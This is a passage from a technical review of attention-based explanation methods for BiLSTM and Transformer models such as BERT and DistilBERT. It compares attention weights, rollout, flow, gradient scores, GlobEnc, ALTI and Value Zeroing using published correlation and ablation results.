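Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other scores on twelve tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews, identifying diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions. The leave-one-out score was the shift in the predicted class probabilities when a word was removed. The gradient score was the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to the word's entry in the one-hot input. By the chain rule, that derivative is the dot product of the word's vector and the output's gradient with respect to that vector, so the score is the absolute value of gradient times input.

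They also stopped the gradient from passing through the attention weights, so the score measures how the output responds to a small change in a word with those weights held fixed. In the hand-worked head, this keeps the value path and cuts the query-key path.

That choice makes agreement with attention easier to reach, most obviously in a simpler encoder that they also tested. There, $h_t$ depends only on word $t$, through a linear projection and a ReLU. Leave out constant terms and write $w$ for the direction that the final layer uses, and the gradient score becomes

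$$g_t \propto \alpha_t\,|h_t \cdot w|$$

The attention weight is itself a factor in the gradient score, so the two can hardly fail to correlate. In the BiLSTM, each $h_s$ depends on every word in the text. With $J_{ts}$ for the derivative of $h_s$ with respect to the word vector $x_t$, the score is

$$g_t \propto \Big|\sum_s \alpha_s\, x_t J_{ts}\, w^\top\Big|$$

Word $t$ now gets credit through every position it influenced, and its own attention weight is only one term among many.

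The results follow this pattern. The table gives mean Kendall correlations with the attention weights for half of the tasks. Where there are two numbers, one is for each predicted class.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, single sentences (SST) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Sentiment, full reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
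| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Question answering (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence-pair inference (SNLI) | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

A correlation of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Nearly every correlation on the full reviews was statistically significant, but mostly because the reviews average 179 words, and with that many words even a weak relationship is easy to detect.

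Low correlations with attention would be weak evidence on their own, since any two scores might rank unimportant words differently. Jain and Wallace therefore ran a control, correlating the gradient scores with the leave-one-out scores. On average, the correlation between these two was about 0.2 to 0.25 higher than either score's correlation with attention, with SNLI the only exception. Unimportant words should have added the same noise to all three comparisons, so noise alone would not explain the gap. The simple encoder's attention weights also correlated with leave-one-out scores about 0.375 more strongly than the BiLSTM's did, which is hard to explain if noise alone kept the correlations down.

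The control is good evidence that the attention weights were the outlier, but it doesn't show that the other two scores were accurate. Adding the gap of 0.2 to attention's average correlation gives a correlation of only about 0.5 between gradients and leave-one-out, so those two ordered roughly a quarter of word pairs differently. Both also measure an effect on the prediction, whereas an attention weight describes an average computed partway through the model. Jain and Wallace decline to treat either score as the ground truth, and they concede that attention might still agree with both on the few most important words, as it did in the invented scores for "Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums".

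A further experiment, which proved more controversial, changed the attention weights directly. Jain and Wallace searched for weights as different as possible from the real ones that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found them. In one negative film review, the model gave most weight to "waste". Moving the weight to "was" left the prediction at 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. This is to be expected if the BiLSTM has already spread the negative sentiment over all the vectors $h_t$, because almost any weighted average of them then gives the same prediction. Diabetes was again different. For patients the model classed as diabetic, moving the weights did change the output, probably because a few words, such as drug names, determine the prediction (the paper doesn't list the words).

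### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation experiments convincing but criticized the search for alternative weights. They mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for every text, so no single trained model had produced the new weights. They also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

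In their own tests, they first checked whether the models needed attention at all. When they forced all weights to be equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on baseball or hockey. They dropped both news tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The models' small need for attention may help explain the very low correlations for baseball or hockey in the table. It can't explain the rest, because the other news task had ordinary correlations of 0.32 to 0.42.

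Next they trained a whole model to imitate the original predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the original ones. This also worked, though the weights could not move as far as in the text-by-text search. On IMDB, such a model reached an F1 of 0.906 with clearly different attention. But when they used its weights to guide a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation, the classifier scored 0.700, compared with 0.863 for equal weights and 0.905 for the original weights.

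So the original weights do pick out words that are informative about the label. But the guided classifier is a different model, so it can't show whether the BiLSTM relied on those words in the way the weights suggest. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, says it is still debated whether attention explains a model's predictions, and cites evidence on both sides. Serrano and Smith found that removing the items with the highest gradient scores flipped a decision more easily than removing those with the highest attention. Vashishth and colleagues argued that attention explains predictions better on kinds of task that the earlier papers had left out.

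### From one attention layer to many

These experiments are weak evidence about Transformers, because the two designs use attention differently. The BiLSTM mixes the words in its recurrent network and uses attention only to pool the results at the end, whereas a Transformer mixes words only through attention. The BiLSTM's attention layer also averages the vectors $h_t$ directly, with no separate value matrix, residual connection or further layers on top.

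Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) measured this difference in *Order in the Court*. They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five tasks, once normally and once with all attention weights forced to be equal. The BiLSTM lost at most 0.008 in accuracy. DistilBERT lost 0.011 on film reviews, 0.101 on SNLI and 0.180 on MNLI, a harder inference task. By this measure, attention is a much better candidate for explaining a Transformer's predictions than a BiLSTM's, because the BiLSTM performs almost as well without learned attention weights.

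One difficulty with the BiLSTM does carry over to Transformers. From the second layer up, a Transformer's attention weights also apply to positions whose vectors already mix several words.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input words. Both treat the network as a graph in which every token at one layer has a link to every token at the layer below. For the strength of the links they average the attention weights over heads into a matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ for layer $\ell$, then allow for the residual connection by mixing in an identity matrix:

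$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

*Attention rollout* multiplies these matrices from the bottom up:

$$R^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(1)} = A^{(1)}$$

Each entry of $R^{(\ell)}$ is the sum of the values of all routes from a token at layer $\ell$ down to an input token, and a route's value is the product of the weights on its links.

In this example, a two-layer model receives a classification symbol (CLS) and the word "key" as input. The rows and columns below are in that order, and each row shows one token's attention to both tokens.

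$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the identity matrix and halving gives

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rollout score of "key" for CLS is then 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42, and the score of CLS for itself is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.58. Raw attention in layer 2 gives "key" only 0.1. Rollout gives it more because the CLS position had already taken in much of "key" in layer 1, so its attention to itself in layer 2 is partly attention to "key".

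*Attention flow* uses the same graph but treats the links as pipes with limited capacity. The score is the largest amount that can flow between two tokens, and each route can carry only as much as its narrowest link. One route from CLS at the top to "key" at the bottom carries min(0.95, 0.4) = 0.4 and the other carries min(0.05, 0.8) = 0.05, for a total of 0.45. The total from CLS to itself is 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65. The two scores add up to 1.10 because each is calculated independently. Flow also takes much more computation than rollout, growing with the fourth power of the text length rather than the square.

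Both methods fix the residual connection's share at one half regardless of the vectors, ignore the feed-forward network, and assume that all value vectors are equally long. This last assumption fails badly for an attention sink. Abnar and Zuidema add that GPT-type models need a correction, because early tokens are visible to every later token and so accumulate score because of their position.

### The verb-number experiment

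To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small Transformer with 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. Every token could attend to every other. The model read a sentence up to its verb and predicted from the final CLS vector whether the verb should be singular or plural. It was right 96% of the time. In "the key to the cabinets", the cue word is "key", and "cabinets" is an attractor, a noun of the opposite number that may mislead the model.

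Abnar and Zuidema compared CLS's attention at each layer with two reference scores. The first was blank-out, with the unknown-word symbol as the placeholder and the probability of the correct answer as the output. The second was input gradients, for which the paper gives no formula. These are the mean Spearman correlations over 2,000 test sentences.

| Reference | Attention score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
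|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

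Raw attention agrees well with the reference scores in layer 1, where each position still holds only its own word, but the agreement drops sharply once positions combine information from several words. By layer 6, rollout and flow agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. The size of their advantage depends heavily on the reference. In layer 6, rollout's agreement with blank-out is 0.42 higher than raw attention's, but its agreement with gradients is only 0.08 higher.

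In layer 1, the correlation drops from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout. Rollout only halves the weights in that layer and adds one half to CLS's score for itself. This leaves the order of all the other tokens unchanged, so the whole drop must come from CLS moving to the top of the ranking. Moving one token can lower the correlation that much. For example, if two methods rank ten tokens identically and one of them then moves the last token to first place, the Spearman correlation falls from 1 to 0.45.

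This also affects how to read the rest of the table. CLS's share of its own rollout score shrinks with each layer, a pattern Abnar and Zuidema observe for residual connections in general. Some of rollout's rise from 0.32 to 0.71 may therefore come from CLS falling back down the ranking rather than from rollout tracing words better. A version of the table without CLS would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

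Rollout's high score in layer 6 may come mostly from attention in the lower layers. In the paper's examples, raw attention is close to uniform above layer 3. If it were exactly uniform in layers 4 to 6, multiplying the three matrices would give CLS one eighth of its own layer-3 rollout plus seven eighths of the average layer-3 rollout over all positions. Rollout in the top layer would then mostly measure which words received attention from the whole sentence in the lower layers. That seems to be a good guide to what matters for this task, but it has little to do with CLS's own attention near the output.

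### How much the averages hide

The correlations varied widely between sentences. The paper reports a spread next to each average, presumably a standard deviation. The spread in correlation with blank-out is 0.49 for raw attention in layer 3, 0.39 for raw attention in layer 6, and 0.24 for rollout in layer 6. With 2,000 sentences, the averages are precise to about 0.01, so rollout's advantage over raw attention against blank-out is real. But raw attention's layer-6 average of 0.29 is a poor guide to any one sentence. If the correlations follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of the sentences have a negative one.

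Part of this spread is due to chance, since the Spearman correlation between two unrelated rankings of ten tokens has a standard deviation of 0.33. If the spread is larger than chance would produce at the sentences' actual lengths, then raw attention in the middle layers correlates positively with blank-out in some sentences and negatively in others, which the average of −0.11 does not show.

Correlations were much weaker for the paper's second model, DistilBERT trained on film-review sentiment. Over 100 sentences, no attention score's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.14 at any reported layer. In layer 6, rollout and flow reached 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.09 for raw attention, but the spread was about 0.2. These differences are too small to rank the methods, and Abnar and Zuidema claim only that theirs are "slightly better". The table for this model has no blank-out scores, so the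 high correlations of 0.70 and 0.71 come from one small model and one grammatical task.

### The missing comparison

Abnar and Zuidema did not correlate gradients with blank-out, the comparison that Jain and Wallace had used as their control. This correlation can't be inferred from the other figures. If rollout correlates at 0.71 with blank-out and at 0.54 with gradients in a given sentence, the correlation between blank-out and gradients could be anything from −0.21 to 0.98. So the paper shows that rollout improves on raw attention, but not how much agreement one could have expected.

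Neely and colleagues ran something close to the missing control. Besides attention, they computed LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and two related methods for 500 texts per task. The methods that don't use attention had a mean Kendall correlation of 0.43 with one another in the BiLSTM, but a discouraging 0.11 in DistilBERT. On single-sentence sentiment, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which are designed to measure the same quantity, fell from 0.87 in the BiLSTM to 0.05 in DistilBERT.

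| Mean Kendall correlation | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The other methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |

In the BiLSTM, attention was the outlier, as Jain and Wallace had found. In DistilBERT, where the attention score is rollout, it agreed with the other methods slightly more than they agreed among themselves, so there was no consensus for it to depart from. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, reports similar results with Spearman and Pearson correlations, so the choice of statistic is unlikely to explain them.

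Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate explanation methods. They argue that if agreement were the test, at most one of their methods could be close to the ideal for DistilBERT, and the correlations would not show which one. They add that a text may have several equally faithful rankings, for instance when two words together produce a contradiction.

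That argument seems right about grading, but some of the disagreement has a more mundane source. Grad-SHAP is an approximation built on Integrated Gradients, so the two should nearly agree. Their correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.97 in the BiLSTM, but only from 0.39 to 0.55 in DistilBERT. With such similar methods differing that much, numerical instability may account for a good part of the low correlations. DeepLift's scores are also doubtful here, because it is known to fail in networks that multiply signals.

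Some methods do agree more closely. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarisation, found a Spearman correlation of 0.64 between attention and DeepLift on the XSum news dataset, the highest of any pair. Attention and LIME correlated at only 0.1.

### Independent benchmarks and the explained class

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) raised a different objection to Abnar and Zuidema's evaluation. Chefer, Gur and Wolf noted that blank-out and gradients both come from the network under study, and that the evaluation had no benchmark whose answers were independent of that network. Abnar and Zuidema also compared rollout and flow only with raw attention.

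Their own tests included such benchmarks, comparing heatmaps with the outlines of objects in photographs, and word scores with the passages that people had marked as the reason for a film review's rating. Rollout beat raw attention on the photographs by every measure they used, and their own method, which combines LRP with gradients of the attention weights, beat both. Although these benchmarks are independent, a high score against the passages that people chose is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. If a model recognised cows by the grass around them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the grass and score badly against the cow's outline.

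The verb-number task could have avoided this problem, because the subject determines the verb's number and the model predicted it correctly 96% of the time. But Abnar and Zuidema showed only a few examples and did not count how often each method ranked the subject first.

Chefer and colleagues also pointed out that rollout is the same whichever class one wants to explain. The formula makes this plain: it contains attention weights and nothing else, and the model computes those before it arrives at any prediction. The same holds for raw attention and flow. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, measured the effect in BERT on four sentiment datasets. They ranked the tokens once as an explanation of "positive" and once as an explanation of "negative", and computed the Kendall correlation between the two rankings. For raw attention and for rollout it was 1.00 on all four. For several methods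 that use gradients, including their own, it was below 0.05. (Rollout also did worse than raw attention on three of the four datasets when they deleted the highest-ranked tokens.)

With only two classes, even a good score can have a correlation of 1.00 between its rankings for the two classes. The two probabilities add up to one, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Switching from "positive" to "negative" reverses the sign of a signed score, and so reverses the ranking. A score that keeps only the size of the effect, such as Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out, gives the same ranking for both classes, as attention does. The test by Han and colleagues therefore separates signed scores from unsigned ones, and is less useful for judging which unsigned scores are accurate.

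The limitation is more serious when a model chooses among many outputs. A model that predicts the next word has tens of thousands of candidates, and different parts of the context may make different candidates more likely, but attention gives the same ranking of context tokens for every candidate.

Sign also matters in the verb-number task. For "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun, both rollout and flow gave high scores to the subject "article" and to the attractor "systems". Blanking out "article" should make the correct verb form less likely and blanking out "systems" should make it more likely, but unsigned weights can't show this difference.

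## Gradient measures of mixing in BERT

The early comparisons used gradient scores to explain a prediction. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues studied BERT with Hidden Token Attribution, which uses gradients to explain a vector inside the network instead.

### Hidden Token Attribution

Write $x_j^0$ for the vector of token $j$ as it enters BERT, and $x_i^\ell$ for the vector of target token $i$ after layer $\ell$. Each vector has 768 entries, so the derivative of one with respect to the other is a table of 768 × 768 numbers. Hidden Token Attribution takes the size (norm) of this table and divides it by the total over all input tokens:

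$$c_{ij}^\ell = \frac{\left\| \partial x_i^\ell / \partial x_j^0 \right\|}{\sum_k \left\| \partial x_i^\ell / \partial x_k^0 \right\|}$$

Brunner and colleagues used the size of the gradient rather than gradient times input because they wanted to measure how much a token mattered, not whether it made a decision more or less likely. The score doesn't depend on any task, so they could use the original BERT without further training.

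They ran it on the 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) in the development set of MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. A token's median share of its own vector was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. With about 53 tokens per pair, an equal split would give each less than 2%. The token usually remained the largest single contributor to its own vector. It was always the largest in the first three layers, but another token contributed more in 18% of cases in layer 6 and 30% in the last two layers.

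The mixing was also mostly local. Immediate neighbours contributed the most at every depth, though tokens more than ten positions away contributed more in later layers than in early ones. The attention formula gives neighbours no extra weight, so BERT must have learned this pattern. The classification symbol, CLS, was an exception and drew mainly on the tokens around the separator between the two sentences. Brunner and colleagues suspect this comes from BERT's training, which included judging whether one sentence followed another.

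These percentages are easy to misread because the formula adds up the sizes of many separate contributions. Suppose a token's own contribution has length 1 and 50 context tokens contribute vectors of length 0.1, all perpendicular to one another. The context lengths add up to 5, which gives the token a share of 17%. If the context vectors are added together first, their sum has a length of only 0.71, and the token's share is 59%. According to *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022), Kobayashi and colleagues made the second kind of comparison in 2021 and found that BERT mostly preserves a token's vector. Both findings could be correct, even though they seem to conflict.

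A low share also doesn't mean that most of the word's information is gone. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover each input token from its vector in the last layer, and the map picked the right token out of those in the same input 93% of the time.

### Why the attention weights are not unique

The same paper proves that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. For a given target token, a head contributes $\sum_j \alpha_j t_j$ to the layer, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $t_j = v_j W_O$ is that token's transformed value vector. Brunner and colleagues asked whether one could recover the weights from this output and the vectors $t_j$.

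Suppose the input has $n$ tokens and each value vector has $d_h$ entries. Any alternative set of weights has the form $\alpha_j + \delta_j$, and the changes $\delta_j$ have to meet three conditions:

1. The output stays the same, so $\sum_j \delta_j t_j = 0$. Every $t_j$ comes from a vector with $d_h$ entries, so this amounts to at most $d_h$ independent equations.
2. The new weights still sum to one, so $\sum_j \delta_j = 0$. This adds one equation.
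3. No weight becomes negative. Softmax weights are all greater than zero, so sufficiently small changes always satisfy this.

The system has $n$ unknowns and at most $d_h + 1$ equations, so it has infinitely many solutions whenever $n > d_h + 1$. In BERT, $d_h = 64$, so the attention weights are not unique for inputs longer than 65 tokens.

For example, take a head whose values are single numbers, and three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2.

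| Weights | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.60 + 0.40 = 1 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.40 + 0.60 = 1 |
| 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0.02 + 0.98 = 1 |

The middle token gets most of the attention in the first row and almost none in the last, but this difference cannot affect any later part of the network.

The proof shows that the output doesn't determine the weights, but not that the weights are arbitrary, because the model computes only one set for each input. Ablation can also distinguish the rows, since setting the middle value to zero lowers the output by 0.60 in the first row and by 0.02 in the last.

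### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention*, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output by projecting out every pattern $\delta$ that satisfies the first condition. In the example, the effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4), the smallest set of weights that still gives an output of 1. Effective weights need not sum to one, and some can be negative.

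On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, raw attention to the separator token reaches a peak in BERT's middle layers, and raw attention to punctuation reaches a similar peak in layers 10 to 12. Neither peak appears in effective attention. Brunner and colleagues conclude that the attention in these peaks was irrelevant to the output.

Short value vectors probably explain much of this. The effective weight of token $j$ can always be written as $t_j \cdot u$, where the vector $u$ is the same for all tokens, so a token with a very short $t_j$ tends to get a small effective weight. Norm-weighted attention gives such tokens low scores for the same reason.

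Effective attention, however, depends on the length of the input. Brunner and colleagues found that with fewer than 64 tokens there was nothing to remove, so effective attention was identical to raw attention. A separator with a short value vector would therefore keep all its weight in a 40-token passage but could lose most of it in a 120-token one. This makes effective attention a poor measure of contribution. Norm-weighted attention seems the better choice because it works the same way at any length.

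### One head compared with the whole path from the input

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied Hidden Token Attribution to each of BERT's 144 heads. They used 1,800 sentence pairs from the MNLI inference dataset and kept only inputs of up to 64 tokens, so that non-unique attention weights could not distort the comparison. For each head, they correlated the attention weights with the gradient of the head's output with respect to either the vectors entering the head's layer or the input tokens.

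| Gradient taken back to | Pearson correlation with attention | Spearman correlation with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors entering the layer | Over 0.85 in 90% of heads | Over 0.95 in 75% of heads |
| Input tokens | Median under 0.25 in the last four layers | Median under 0.25 in the last layer |

The gradient formula for a single head makes the high correlations in the first row almost inevitable, because the attention weight multiplies both the value path and the query-key path. If the weights are held fixed, each token's share is exactly its attention weight. So within a single head, Hidden Token Attribution overrates attention sinks just as raw attention does. Pascual and colleagues took the high correlations as evidence that Hidden Token Attribution works. The correlations show that the other factors in the gradient vary little between tokens, but they don't show that either score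 measures contribution.

The correlations with the input tokens are more informative. They fall with depth because the later layers attend to vectors that already mix several words. Heads in the early layers attended mostly to preceding tokens, and heads in the later layers mostly to following ones. When Pascual and colleagues traced the heads back to the input, this difference largely disappeared after layer 4, by which point the later tokens already carried information from the earlier ones.

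Some heads attended almost entirely to CLS and the separators, but their gradients were spread over the whole input. Pascual and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the separators to store general context. They may be right, but it seems at least as likely that these heads add almost nothing to their layer, since separators usually have short value vectors. The gradient shares always sum to one, however little a head adds, so such a head can still look as if it gathers context from the whole input.

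### GlobEnc and ALTI

Attention rollout traces the path back to the input, but it assumes that all value vectors have the same norm and that the residual connection always contributes half. GlobEnc and ALTI, two methods from 2022, still multiply matrices across layers as rollout does, but replace the entries in those matrices.

Both build on a way of splitting up the attention block that Kobayashi and colleagues published in 2021. Once the attention weights and the standard deviation in the layer normalisation are known, the block's output for target token $i$ is a sum of one vector per context token, plus constants:

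$$y_i = \sum_j T_{ij} + \text{constants}$$

The target token's own vector $T_{ii}$ includes the residual connection. Kobayashi and colleagues used the length of $T_{ij}$ as the score. Modarressi and colleagues applied the layer's second normalisation to each $T_{ij}$ before measuring its length. Their method, GlobEnc, leaves out the feed-forward network because it is nonlinear and its output therefore doesn't split into one part per token.

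Ferrando and colleagues kept to the attention block in ALTI but measured distance instead of length:

$$c_{ij} \propto \max\left(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1\right)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. It was chosen over the Euclidean norm because a few entries in these models are extremely large, and squaring them would make them dominate the score.

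The vector $y_i - T_{ij}$ is the output without token $j$'s contribution, so the score is how much the output shrinks when that contribution is removed. This makes ALTI a kind of ablation, with the attention weights and the normalisation held fixed. Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −1), for a total of (4, 1).

| Token's vector | Output without it | Size of the remainder | ALTI share | Share by length |
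|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 75% | 48% |
| (1, 2) | (3, −1) | 4 | 25% | 36% |
| (0, −1) | (4, 2) | 6 | 0% | 16% |

ALTI gives the third token a score of zero because the output would be larger without it. A zero is reasonable for finding what the output is made of, but it hides that the token reduced the output.

#### GlobEnc against gradients

Modarressi and colleagues used gradients as the reference. They trained BERT on sentiment (SST-2), inference (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain), then multiplied each score's matrices through all 12 layers to get each input token's score for CLS. The table gives the mean Spearman correlations between these scores and a form of gradient times input for the correct class.

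| Score in the matrices | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Raw attention with a fixed residual (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| The same, with the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both normalisations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

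Rollout correlated with gradients at 0.54 in Abnar and Zuidema's small verb-number model, but here the correlation was close to zero or negative. Most of the improvement over rollout comes from including the value vectors and the actual size of the residual. Adding only the first normalisation eliminates the agreement. Modarressi and colleagues found that this normalisation multiplies a few entries by extreme learned factors, while the second has opposite extremes in the same places, and they suspect that the two partly cancel. Including both normalisations raises the correlations by only 0.03 to 0.06 compared with including neither.

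Multiplying the matrices across layers matters much more. On SST-2, the last layer's GlobEnc matrix alone had a correlation of only 0.41 with the gradients. The full method's correlations in two other models were 0.76 to 0.83 for the larger version of BERT and 0.47 to 0.68 for ELECTRA, a similar model with a different training task.

Attention-based scores are much faster to compute than gradients between hidden vectors. For 256 sentences, a layer-by-layer version of Hidden Token Attribution took about two hours, while all the attention-based scores together took five seconds.

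#### ALTI against ablation

Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and measured comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). They did not report correlations with gradients. The table lists comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for three of the BERT models they tested.

| Score | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.204, 0.076 | 0.192, 0.052 | 0.284, 0.145 |
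| Gradient times input (by length) | 0.199, 0.080 | 0.197, 0.056 | 0.279, 0.149 |
| Integrated Gradients (by length) | 0.223, 0.084 | 0.214, 0.060 | 0.315, 0.171 |
| Rollout | 0.074, 0.270 | 0.090, 0.185 | 0.108, 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174, 0.125 | 0.207, 0.117 | 0.251, 0.178 |
| ALTI | 0.317, 0.044 | 0.308, 0.031 | 0.372, 0.088 |

ALTI ranks first on every measure. Part of its lead may come from the test itself, which uses ablation and so favors scores that resemble ablation. But ALTI's ablation happens inside each layer, whereas the test removes whole words from the input, so ALTI's success was not guaranteed.

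The ALTI experiments also help explain the odd effect of normalisation on GlobEnc. When Ferrando and colleagues replaced ALTI's distances with lengths, which gives the combination that failed in Modarressi and colleagues' table, comprehensiveness on SST-2 fell from 0.300 to 0.134. (Both versions used Euclidean length, which is why the first score is 0.300 and not 0.317.) Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference. The second normalisation therefore seems to help GlobEnc mainly by correcting a problem that comes from measuring contributions by length.

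### Gradients as the yardstick

Modarressi and colleagues treat correlation with gradients as a measure of faithfulness, but the deletion results cast doubt on that. On SST-2, GlobEnc correlated at 0.77 with gradient times input, yet it did worse than gradient times input on both measures in Ferrando and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different trained copies of BERT, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a high correlation with gradients doesn't guarantee a good result under ablation.

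One reason is that a gradient measures sensitivity. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* makes this objection to Hidden Token Attribution, which ignores the input vector altogether. Modarressi and colleagues do multiply by the input, but they then take the length of the resulting list of products instead of adding the products up:

$$\left\| \nabla_{x_j} f \odot x_j \right\| \quad \text{instead of} \quad \nabla_{x_j} f \cdot x_j$$

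The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If the products are 3 and −3, their sum is 0, which is the first-order estimate of the effect of setting the token's vector to zero. But the vector (3, −3) has length 4.2, so a token whose effects cancel out can rank near the top, and the score no longer estimates the effect of any ablation.

The choice of gradient method also matters. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared four methods on tabular data about criminal defendants and loan applicants. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Only the second pair multiplies gradients by the input, so this looks like the difference between sensitivity and contribution.

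The split was less clear for text. In a recurrent network that sorted news by topic, plain gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words. Word vectors may vary less in length than the values in tabular data, so multiplying by them would change the ranking less. The BERT results fit this explanation, since the comprehensiveness of gradient saliency and gradient times input differs by only 0.005 on each task in the table above.

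Other gradient methods disagree more sharply in Transformers, as the low correlations between Integrated Gradients and DeepLift in DistilBERT showed. Neely and colleagues also tested two methods that approximate the same Shapley values, one based on Integrated Gradients and the other on DeepLift, and found Kendall correlations of only 0.04 to 0.18 between them across five tasks. Whether a new score looks faithful or useless could therefore depend on which gradient method it is compared with.

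Some of this disagreement concerns unimportant words. In one film-review sentence from Neely and colleagues, almost every method highlighted "technically", yet the average Kendall correlation between the methods was 0.01. Conversely, GlobEnc's high correlations show that it ranks most of the sentence as the gradients do, but not that it finds the word that decided the prediction.

Gradients are even more doubtful as a reference in newer models that normalise before attention, where gradient times input is zero for every context token in the last layer.

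## Value Zeroing against gradients and attention in BERT

GlobEnc's evaluation used gradients as the standard for judging other scores. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tests both gradients and attention on sentences in which the right answer depends on a known word, and proposes Value Zeroing as a better score than either.

### The procedure

For a sentence of $n$ tokens, Value Zeroing works like this:

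1. Run the model normally and keep the vectors that enter and leave each layer.
2. In one layer, set token $j$'s value vector to zero in every head. Compute the rest of the layer as usual, with the original attention weights and residual vectors.
3. For every target token $i$, compute the cosine distance between the altered output and the normal one.
4. Repeat for every $j$ and every layer, which gives an $n \times n$ table of scores per layer.
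5. To explain the blank, take its row of the table and divide by the row's total, so that the scores sum to one.

Value Zeroing gives each layer its normal inputs, so a change made in layer 3 never reaches layer 4. Zeroing one token in a layer requires recomputing only that layer, so covering $n$ tokens in all 12 layers takes about as much computation as $n$ full runs of BERT. Leave-one-out takes about the same amount of computation but only scores the tokens for one prediction, whereas Value Zeroing scores every pair of tokens in every layer.

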